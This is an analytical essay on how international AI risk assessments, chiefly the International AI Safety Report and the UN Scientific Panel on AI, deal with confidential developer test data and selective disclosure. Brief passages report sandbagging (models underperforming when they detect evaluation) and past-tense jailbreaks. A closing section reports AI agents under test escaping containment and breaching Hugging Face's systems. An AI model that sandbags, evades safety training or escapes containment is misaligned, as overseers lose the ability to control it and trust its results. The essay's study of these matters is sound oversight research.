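# How an international scientific assessment of AI risk can use confidential evaluation data

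## What a scientific assessment does, and why AI evidence is often confidential

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what the existing evidence on a question shows, written for people who have to make decisions. The best-known example is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN General Assembly set up an assessment body for artificial intelligence in 2025. That body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), issued its preliminary report in July 2026.

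Climate scientists publish most of their measurements, but much of the evidence on AI risk belongs to developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Developers keep a large part of this evidence confidential, partly because some of it would help a competitor or a person trying to build a weapon. An assessment body for AI therefore has to decide how to handle results that it cannot publish or may never see.

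### Assessment, research, regulation and inspection

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can easily identify the product, the participants and the authority that issued it. They insist on the word "public" because it separates an assessment from the technical advice that a minister receives in private. Confidential evidence makes it harder for an assessment to be public in this sense. An intelligence briefing can rely on secret sources and still serve its purpose, but an assessment that shows none of the grounds for its conclusions is close to private advice, even if it is published.

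Assessors mostly judge observations that researchers have already made, although Clark and colleagues allow that some assessments carry out new research. A committee of the US National Academies, which compared eight assessments of global environmental change, emphasised deliberation, in which experts review and synthesise knowledge together to answer questions that users need answered. The committee concluded that neither the standards for judging science nor those for judging democratic policymaking fit assessments.

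An assessment body only tells regulators what the evidence shows, and the regulators decide what companies may do. An inspector checks whether a particular company or site complies with a rule, and usually has the legal power to demand files. Assessment bodies normally lack that power, so they depend on what others publish or agree to share.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Nobody can easily measure whether an assessment changed a decision, because economics and politics push on the same decision at the same time. Scholars of science advice therefore look at properties that make influence more likely. In 2003 Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, named three of these properties: credibility, salience and legitimacy. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, had already defined them at length:

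- **Credibility**: the audience believes that the information meets scientific and technical standards.
- **Salience**: the information bears on choices that the audience actually faces, and arrives in time to matter.
- **Legitimacy**: the audience regards the process as unbiased, and as fair to its own interests and concerns.

Each audience judges these properties for itself, so one government can accept a report that another rejects. Cash and colleagues also argue that each property has a threshold, and that strength in two does not make up for a serious shortfall in the third. The scheme began in environmental policy, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied it to health, renaming the first two properties "quality" and "relevance".

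The IPCC's 2007 report contains a well-known error that hurt its credibility. In a passage quoted by The Hindu, the report called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner "very high". The claim came from a report by the World Wide Fund for Nature, a campaigning organisation, and no journal had reviewed it. Governments in the region had reason to care about the subject, and the draft had gone through the IPCC's ordinary multistep review. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010), no reviewer challenged the claim, and the error drew wide notice only in November 2009.

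The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience. Its main audience was the governments that had joined the UN biodiversity convention, and they had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen. According to Cash and colleagues, these governments largely ignored the result. The example for legitimacy is again the IPCC. In its early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective. These examples are imperfect, because the glacier claim was one passage in a very long report, and complaints about who takes part tend to turn into doubts about the findings.

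Efforts to raise one of the three can lower another. When officials help frame the questions, an assessment becomes more relevant but also looks political. Confidential evidence creates similar conflicts. Authors who leave it out may have little to say about the newest models, which governments most want to know about. If they use it without showing it, readers have to take the finding on trust. If only some authors may read it, the rest put their names to a conclusion they could not examine, and their home countries can fairly complain.

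### Openness of process, of data and of uncertainty

An assessment can be open in at least three ways, and a body can offer one without the others. Openness of process means that outsiders can see who decided what and how the authors dealt with the comments they received. Openness of data means that someone outside the author group can obtain the evidence and check it. Openness of uncertainty means that the authors state how confident they are and why. Some bodies express this confidence in calibrated language, which uses fixed terms that each correspond to a stated probability range or level of confidence.

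The assessments made under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, show that the three do not always occur together. The panel on atmospheric science gathered researchers from many countries to review current work, and put the result through intensive peer review. Yet the National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments* found that the treaty's panels did not treat uncertainty consistently, even within individual panels.

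The treaty's panel on technology and economics worked differently. It convened confidential working groups of experts from firms that faced similar problems, such as making insulating foam without ozone-depleting gases. It had no peer review, but the organisers trusted that people with overlapping expertise and competing interests would catch one another's self-serving claims. Readers saw little of the process or the data, but when a group could not agree, which was rare, it printed the dissenting view.

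The National Academies committee judged this panel a conspicuous success, which is decent evidence that closed data can support good advice. But I would not apply the lesson directly to AI, and the committee does not suggest doing so in its account.

The panel's success depended on the firms' interests closely matching the treaty's needs, and as the two diverged, the panel had more difficulty attracting participants. A foam maker gains from sharing a working substitute, but an AI developer may gain nothing from sharing a worrying test result about its own product.

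The glacier error shows how open data can expose mistakes that review misses. The IPCC report named its source, so Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University, could trace the claim to its origins, one of which was a news story about an unpublished study. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, later reviewed the IPCC's procedures. According to Scientific American, it found that unreviewed material was often relevant and asked authors to evaluate it properly and flag it, but did not ask for a ban. Confidential AI tests are a harder case, because a flag would warn readers but give them no source to check. Even if an assessment body published every draft and reviewer comment on a chapter, outsiders could not check a central figure taken from a test report that only three of the chapter's authors had read.

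### The evidence at stake

Most of this evidence comes from model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Results, methods or records that developers or governments withhold are confidential evaluation data.

Capability tests measure what a model could do. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, lists the usual forms: benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems; red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults; and human uplift studies, which examine how much a model helps people with a task. The paper cites work in which the phrasing of the questions or the structure of the test changed the results substantially, and in which ten runs of one science benchmark gave noisy results. A score alone is therefore not very informative, and a checker also needs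 the prompts, the number of runs and the tools the model had.

Safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and whether it keeps refusing under attack. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's tests of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content but did not account for users who remove the safeguards through fine-tuning, a cheap round of further training. Outsiders can make such a criticism only when they know how the developer ran the test.

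Records of internal use cover what a company's own staff do with its models, including unreleased ones. These records matter more as developers use existing models to build the next ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that private firms now make many decisions about safeguards, deployment thresholds and release internally, and a researcher with access only to the public product cannot reconstruct them.

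Incident logs, which record failures and misuse, are the least confidential of the four kinds of evidence. The panel points to independent databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to upcoming EU requirements to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. For models that anyone can download, even the developer may have no record of what went wrong.

### Why holders withhold it, and what would help

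Any of this material may contain **trade secrets**. A detailed capability test may reveal how a developer gets the best performance out of a model, and internal records may reveal what it plans to build. Disclosure harms the developer if rivals use the information, though the harm usually fades as the technology moves on. Reviewers with no stake in a competitor can read the material under a confidentiality agreement. The assessment body can also publish it later, or publish totals and averages in place of each company's figures (aggregation). But because there are only a handful of leading developers, an average may still reveal a lot about each company's figures.

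Delaying publication does little to make **hazardous content** safer to release. A safeguard test may contain a working method for getting past a model's refusals, and a biology test may contain correct answers about a pathogen. Those answers will be as dangerous in five years as they are now, and any reader could misuse them. It helps more to publish the finding without the dangerous details. Assessors can often report that a model gave an expert useful help at a difficult step without describing the step, while a few vetted specialists check the full record in a secure setting.

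**Test questions** raise a different problem. If the answers are public, models can memorise them during training and then score well without being able to solve similar problems. The panel reports that testers increasingly keep their data sets private for this reason. The developer should not see the questions either, so a confidentiality agreement that lets it keep them does not help. An independent holder can keep the questions in use private, publish the method and the scores, and release old questions after retiring them. Paskov and colleagues recommend releasing test data and code securely so that others can reproduce a result.

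A **contract** may forbid disclosure even when the content is harmless. An outside tester may have accepted terms that require the developer's approval for any publication, or an incident report may fall under an agreement with a customer. Secure computing doesn't remove these restrictions. The parties have to settle publication rights before the work starts, because afterwards the assessor can only ask for a waiver. Their agreement needs to include a deadline for the company's review and a short list of permitted objections.

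When evidence is confidential for reasons of **national security**, a government decides whether to release it, and the developer cannot do so alone even if it is willing. The usual remedies are reviewers with security clearance and a declassified summary. These can work tolerably well within one country. But an international body has members from states that do not trust one another with secrets, so a rule that only cleared members may read a file will divide them by nationality. Using cleared reviewers to make the assessment credible therefore directly damages its legitimacy.

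A single test report can raise all five problems. The company may then use the strongest reason for confidentiality to withhold the whole report, even if that reason applies to only part of it. For example, two pages of hazardous biology justify withholding those two pages, but the company might also withhold a failed safeguard test that would have endangered nobody. An assessor can ask the company to give a reason for each passage it withholds. The assessor can also tell readers, in a redaction statement, whether the material removed from a report mattered to its conclusions.

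### What developers choose to share

All of this assumes that the assessor knows what evidence exists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a worse situation in section 2.1 of its July 2026 report. Developers largely design the safety tests of their own models. Beyond the disclosures required by law, government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and contrasts this with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

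Selected evidence can mislead even when every item in it is true. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, three give alarming results, and it shares only the other seven. However carefully a government expert checks those seven, they will find no errors and no alarming results. Noisy tests make selection easier, because a developer can repeat a test and share only the run it likes best. An international body that gets its evidence through governments may receive results that have been selected twice, first by the developer and then by the government.

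The panel does not measure how much developers hold back, and its remark does not show that any of them hides bad results. A company might share everything that matters, but an assessor without an independent list of the tests cannot tell that company from a less candid one, so the assessor has no sound basis for a statement of confidence about either.

Four questions bring out how an assessment body copes with this position, in AI or in any other field:

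1. **Who holds the evidence?** It may be the company with an interest in the result, a government, or an independent tester.
2. **Who can check it?** The answer should include the evidence's provenance: who produced it, who has already checked it and who may see it. Reading a company's summary is a much weaker check than running the test again.
3. **Who can block publication?** A right to remove a dangerous detail differs greatly from a right to stop an unwelcome conclusion.
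4. **How does the body report gaps?** Readers need to know whether it asked for evidence and met a refusal, saw evidence that it could not print, or never learned what there was to ask for.

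## The International AI Safety Report: a review of existing research led by a chair

The International AI Safety Report leaves out confidential evidence and reviews what others have published. It still depends on developers, because much of the published evidence on the newest models comes from the companies that made them.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

The series began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. World leaders there asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the series' official web page.

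The team issued a short "key update" in October 2025, arguing in a piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and drew on work published before December 2025. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a think tank's summary, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

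The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 report also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel. He now co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The narrower scope also made the writers more dependent on developers. Outsiders can study bias through public products and copyright through court cases, but developers hold much of the evidence on what the most capable models can do.

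The UK still hosts the series. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 report work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the other five work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright. The front matter contains no budget, so it is unclear who pays for what. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. It named Bengio as chair for 2025 only, but he went on to chair the 2026 edition. The forewords to that edition give no date for a third edition.

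### How a draft becomes a report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures only a few pages long, gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. The secretariat recruits the writers on the chair's behalf, organises the meetings and collects the comments.

For the 2026 edition, two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with three chapter leads and 28 other writers, mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups. Specialists outside the team read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior academic advisers, a government-nominated advisory panel, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writing team decided which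 comments to accept and, under Bengio's leadership, had full discretion over the content.

The advisory panel has less power than its membership suggests. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice of July 2025 lists France's national coordinator for AI and a chief scientific adviser in the British government, alongside professors and a Sony executive. But Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy. Under the 2024 rules, it meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio in the chair. He and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and if that fails, he decides. A member who still disagrees with the near-final version can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

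It is unclear whether that right still exists. The rules on organisation and disputes apply only to the interim and final versions of the first report, and the UK government wrote that it should review them before any further report. By July 2025 the official page recorded a new list of panel members but no change to the rules. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of dissenting views, which could mean that nobody dissented or that members no longer had the option.

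Much of the process is public, including the rules, the writers' names and affiliations, the panel members, the reviewing organisations and the references. The rules do not require anyone to publish the drafts, the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. A reader can therefore learn that OpenAI reviewed a report that describes its own safety tests, but not what it wanted changed. The rules call for openness about contributors' interests, which a list of employers only partly provides. They also allow governments to keep parts of the process confidential for security reasons.

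### Findings that rest on developers' documents

Because the field moves quickly, the writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided that these are of high quality and the writers acknowledge their limits. This allows the report to cite developers' own accounts of their tests. Many citation numbers in the 2026 report carry an asterisk, which appears to mark work from AI companies, since it follows the citations for commercial models such as GPT-5 but not the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions. The asterisk is an incomplete record of provenance because it does not show whether anyone else has checked the evidence.

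One of the report's most prominent findings concerns biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues give three examples:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, while noting that it lacked definitive evidence.
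- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not exclude that further tests would show the model had reached the danger threshold.
- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning under its own safety framework, and added safeguards.

Every citation in these examples is to a document from the company concerned. A reader can use these documents to confirm that the companies announced the decisions, and can ask the public product a few dangerous questions to see whether it refuses. Checking that the tests were inconclusive is much harder, because it would require the test questions, the full results and a version of the model without its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report notes that developers report biological and chemical tests in varying detail, and sometimes withhold the results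 entirely because they are sensitive.

"Could not rule out" is also a loose standard. It applies equally to a model that came close to the threshold and one that the company had not tested very thoroughly. A company has a reason to play down danger, so its admission of possible danger is more believable than a finding of no danger. But the admission may also be advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful.

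The report attributes the finding to companies less clearly in its opening pages than in its biology section. The biology section gives each developer's conclusion about its own model. The page of key developments states that "pre-deployment testing" could not rule out the risk, but not that the developers ran the tests. The Office of the Chair used the same wording in its launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A finding about AI agents changed more. According to the report, agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The announcement describes them completing tasks of "multiple hours" and omits the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, since a model may complete short tasks reliably and long ones occasionally, but a minister who read only the announcement would get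 a different impression of what agents can do.

The source of a finding about human uplift is even harder for a reader to identify. Bengio and colleagues describe a recent study in which people using models without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet at harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. They do not name the organisation behind the study in the text, but they cite the same Anthropic document that supports the account of Claude Opus 4. The main evidence that models now help people with such work therefore comes from a company that sells AI models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment with the public product because it has safeguards.

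The authors handle this result with some care. They call the overall evidence mixed, report that earlier studies found little or no effect, and ask for larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund another study but had not reported its results when the authors wrote.

The developers also supplied the data for a chart that compares models with human experts on tests relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The best models approach or exceed the experts on a range of these tests. All the listed sources are documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Readers can check the chart's scores against these documents, but the chart can include only the tests that the companies chose to publish.

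Evidence on cyberattacks raises a similar difficulty. The International AI Safety Report cites five sources for the statement that developers increasingly find attackers using their models, and all five carry the asterisk. The companies presumably rely on records of what their users typed, which outsiders cannot search. The executive summary simply states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use AI in their operations. That is probably right, but the companies' accounts are weaker evidence of how much the AI helped, and the report acknowledges that such sources rarely allow anyone to judge this with confidence.

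An outside geographer could trace the IPCC's glacier error to its origins, but outsiders can trace most of these AI findings only as far as the company's own document.

### The evaluation gap and what developers keep to themselves

Access to the companies' files would not solve everything, because a model's results in tests before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer through shortcuts. Testers also cannot foresee every use, and researchers have got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

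In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an assessor who saw only the scores would have missed the difference.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Third parties have reportedly got stronger hacking performance from some models than developers recorded before release, by giving them better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task. An assessor with all of a developer's test records would therefore still need to know how hard the developer had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Records of real use would help to show this, but outside researchers rarely get those either.

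The International AI Safety Report treats developers' control over information as a separate problem. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. The report says that protecting trade secrets and security can be a legitimate reason for withholding information, but that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Independent scientists cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any available to the public.

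In biology, the law is another obstacle. Researchers who study whether AI helps people build weapons, or who publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so many test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Several governments have begun to require more disclosure and incident reporting, but the International AI Safety Report describes these rules as too new to judge.

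These warnings are candid but general. The discussion of developers' control comes about thirty pages after the biology findings it affects. The biology section has its own passage on evidence gaps, which mentions withheld results, but the report does not link that passage to particular claims. The report could state beside each such claim whether anyone outside the company had seen the underlying data.

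### The case for a chair with the last word

Speed is the best argument for a review led by a chair. The first interim report appeared six months after the Bletchley summit. The 2026 edition came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence, following two updates the previous autumn. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, whereas the chair of the AI report needs nobody's approval, so the report can reach officials while the AI models it describes are still in use.

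The chair's authority also protects the text from control by any one government. In July 2025 the advisory panel still had an American member, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition omits the United States but lists the other 29 countries, including China, India and the UK, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio confirmed around the launch that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to put their names to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general. If publication had required every government's consent, the refusal could have delayed the report or changed its wording.

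Government backing means little more than nominating an adviser, and the report carries a disclaimer that its contents need not represent the views of any government that supported it. The absence of the United States therefore mainly affects the report's evidence and influence. About 64 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States, so no other government is as well placed to press the leading developers for information. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home, and the United States, which has the most developers, now has nobody in that role.

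One objection is that the chair has too much power. Bengio selects the writers, settles disputes and approves the wording, and he has strong public views. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he argued in an interview with Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. Someone who disagrees with him may doubt that he can keep the two roles separate.

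The chair's defenders can point to the people he appointed, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two well-known sceptics of dramatic claims about AI. The report also states that some experts find it plausible that losing control of AI systems could lead to human extinction, and that others find such outcomes implausible. This is decent evidence of balance, but the chair chose the contributors and can overrule them. Publishing the review comments and the writers' replies would be a better check and would take little time.

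Critics can also object that the series has no standing legal mandate. It rests on a summit request and an arrangement among governments, and no treaty would oblige another country to take over if the UK stopped providing staff. However, this light arrangement let the work start quickly, and a firmer legal basis would not by itself give the report's writers access to any company's files. The UN panel has a formal mandate and faces the same access problem.

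For readers who want to know about the newest models, the report's most serious weakness is its dependence on published evidence. The advantage is that the writers need no confidentiality agreement, so no developer can use one to remove an unwelcome passage. Developers influence the report earlier, when they decide what to publish. The 2024 rules contain no procedure for requesting unpublished results from developers or from the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the secretariat works. When a result is missing, readers cannot tell whether a developer refused to share it or nobody asked.

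## The UN scientific panel on AI: its mandate, first reports and access to evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the formal mandate that the International AI Safety Report lacks, but this mandate gives the panel no more access to developers' files than Bengio's team had when writing that report.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, was adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. Each year the panel must issue one summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any, and it may add thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. Its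 two co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and a United Nations transcript records one such briefing. The panel's work must stay outside the military domain.

The resolution describes the panel's assessments as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It gives the panel no right to request data from a company or a government, and obliges nobody to answer if the panel asks. It contains no rules for storing a confidential file, choosing which members may read it, or citing it. The nearest provision lets the panel informally consult outside experts, who could include a developer's staff.

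The resolution arguably leaves room for confidential evidence, since an unpublished test report could count as existing research and sources do not have to be public. However, a developer's lawyer would want to know who could see the report, how long the panel would keep it and who would be responsible for a leak. The resolution does not specify any of this, so the panel has to rely on published work and whatever others volunteer.

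The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a non-military mandate, which may further narrow the evidence available to it. In its preliminary report, the panel considers chemical and biological misuse outside this mandate wherever the military domain is concerned. A government that tests models for weapons risks could cite the same limit to withhold its results from the panel.

The resolution requires donors' voluntary contributions to be made public, but it does not require anyone to publish members' declarations of interest. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so after appointment.

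The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's future at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end. A developer might hesitate to sign a long data agreement with a panel that may end before the agreement does.

### Appointment and working methods

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. An open call had drawn more than 2,600 applications, he told reporters, according to the UN transcript of the press conference. Three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. The General Assembly voted that month to approve the list. Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", regardless of their technological capacity.

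The United States objected. According to the Inquirer, its speaker said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint about transparency is partly fair, because the resolution required an open call with published criteria but did not require Guterres to explain why he chose these 40 people over the others.

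Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless from the United States, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. But they cannot commit their government to anything, and the panel would need the US government's help to get test results from OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

The resolution left the panel's working methods open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules for conflicts of interest and report preparation. The AI panel has no such plenary, so it could adopt a procedure for confidential evidence without waiting for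 governments to agree on one, although the procedure would not bind any developer. The preliminary report contains no rules of procedure, and its section on the panel's process mostly gives the number of meetings held.

### Three months of work

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN. The drafting staff answered to the panel's members on content and to the university only on administrative matters, to protect the panel's independence.

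Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the panel's preliminary report names no outside reviewers, though the panel now plans to consult outside experts more widely. The report also shows signs of haste. At least eight works appear more than once among its 386 references, and the disclaimer describes members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". These errors are harmless, but they make it harder to assume that someone carefully checked the difficult claims.

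The panel says that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this smooths over disagreement, even though the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Forty people working for three months probably needed wording like this, but the objection is a good one, because a reader who doubts a particular finding cannot tell whether one member disagreed with it or fifteen did. The 2024 rules of the International AI Safety Report at least allowed an adviser who disagreed to have a footnote.

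### How the report expresses uncertainty

The panel does not define its terms for uncertainty in the opening pages, and the table of contents lists no guide to them, so words such as "likely" and "may" seem to carry their everyday meanings. The IPCC, by contrast, ties some of its terms to stated ranges of probability. The panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister cannot tell from this whether the members mean one chance in three or one in a thousand, or whether they agree.

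Some passages convey uncertainty well without a scale. The panel contrasts an American finding, a relative decline in employment of roughly 15 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies may also have measured different things. The panel is more cautious in its later list of evidence gaps, where it says that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

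Sourcing is a bigger weakness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". It cites a blog post about Google by the company's head, Sundar Pichai. The panel therefore applies one company's claim about itself to developers in general, with only the word "reportedly" as a warning. Its reference list also doesn't mark company documents, whereas the International AI Safety Report marks them with an asterisk.

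The panel remarks that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Its only citation for this is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired before he became co-chair of the panel. Both bodies may well be right about developers' control of the evidence, but a government that reads the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent judgements.

Tucker and colleagues go further, arguing that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves and then relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without saying how it corrects for this. The coding figure supports their case. The panel's main chart of test scores supports it less well, because the data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that does not build frontier models. METR, which supplied the estimates of how quickly agents are learning to complete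 longer tasks, is a non-profit that tests AI models and does not build frontier models either. However, the panel does not say how much each organisation depends on developers for access or money, which readers would benefit from knowing.

### What the list of gaps leaves out

The panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- the effect of AI on productivity across the whole economy
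- its effect on jobs
- chemical and biological misuse by people outside governments
- energy use and other environmental effects
- the global supply chain for AI
- how well governance instruments work in practice
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

The gaps the panel lists are only examples, so it is not claiming certainty about everything else. Even so, the list oddly omits both the loss of control over AI agents and developers' unpublished test results. The panel discusses both elsewhere, and describes the developers' advantage thirty pages earlier. If it had listed unpublished test results as a gap, it could also have said which findings they might change.

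In its entry on biology, the panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, although the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The claim about expertise is firmer than anything in the International AI Safety Report, which called the evidence on human uplift mixed. Newer studies may justify the firmer claim, but the entry cites none. It also does not mention that developers test this question and sometimes withhold the results.

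A gap in the evidence can exist because nobody has done the research or because somebody is withholding the results. A government can fund missing research, but it has to negotiate or legislate to get withheld results. Most of the panel's entries read as if the research had not been done. The entry on the environment comes closest to an exception, because the panel notes the lack of standardised reporting.

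The report's next steps are further thematic briefs and input from the Global Dialogue, with no plan to ask developers for data. The panel says in its discussion of testing that outsiders can check some methods on closed models only if "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access", but it does not ask for such access itself.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, dates the attack to 11–13 July and states that OpenAI did not detect it for days. Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed by late July was limited. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials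 and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

On 21 September, ten weeks after the attack, the panel responded with its first thematic brief. Few assessment bodies work that fast. The brief came out in an unedited advance version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, and the panel announced it in a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In July the panel had named the environment and child safety among its likely subjects, so it evidently changed its plans to deal with the incident.

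#### Where the evidence came from

The most important records belonged to OpenAI, which was running the agents. On 26 August the company published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, published independent reviews the same day. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The news agency dpa-AFX's summary of the panel's brief, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, includes the same figures, so the panel very probably took them from these published accounts.

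Hugging Face was a useful additional source because it could examine its own systems and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. Other apparent confirmations are weaker evidence. The panel's July report recommended independent incident databases such as the OECD's, but the OECD entry on this attack is an AI-generated summary of a news article, so it confirms only what the press had reported. Reported dates also vary. dpa-AFX places the hack "between May and July", perhaps because the brief also covers earlier activity by the agents.

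The panel could compare the published reports with one another and with Hugging Face's statements. According to the press release, it also compared the agents' behaviour with earlier research on misaligned agents. It had no power to demand the agents' full messages, their recorded reasoning or the details of the test, and the press release does not mention that members saw any of these. For anything beyond OpenAI's own account, the panel therefore depended on METR and Redwood, and on whatever access OpenAI had given them. Other outsiders had the same difficulty. One expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

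#### What happened, why, and what might follow

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. According to the press release, the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. That statement is clearer than most of the July report. At an event the same day, Bengio similarly distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

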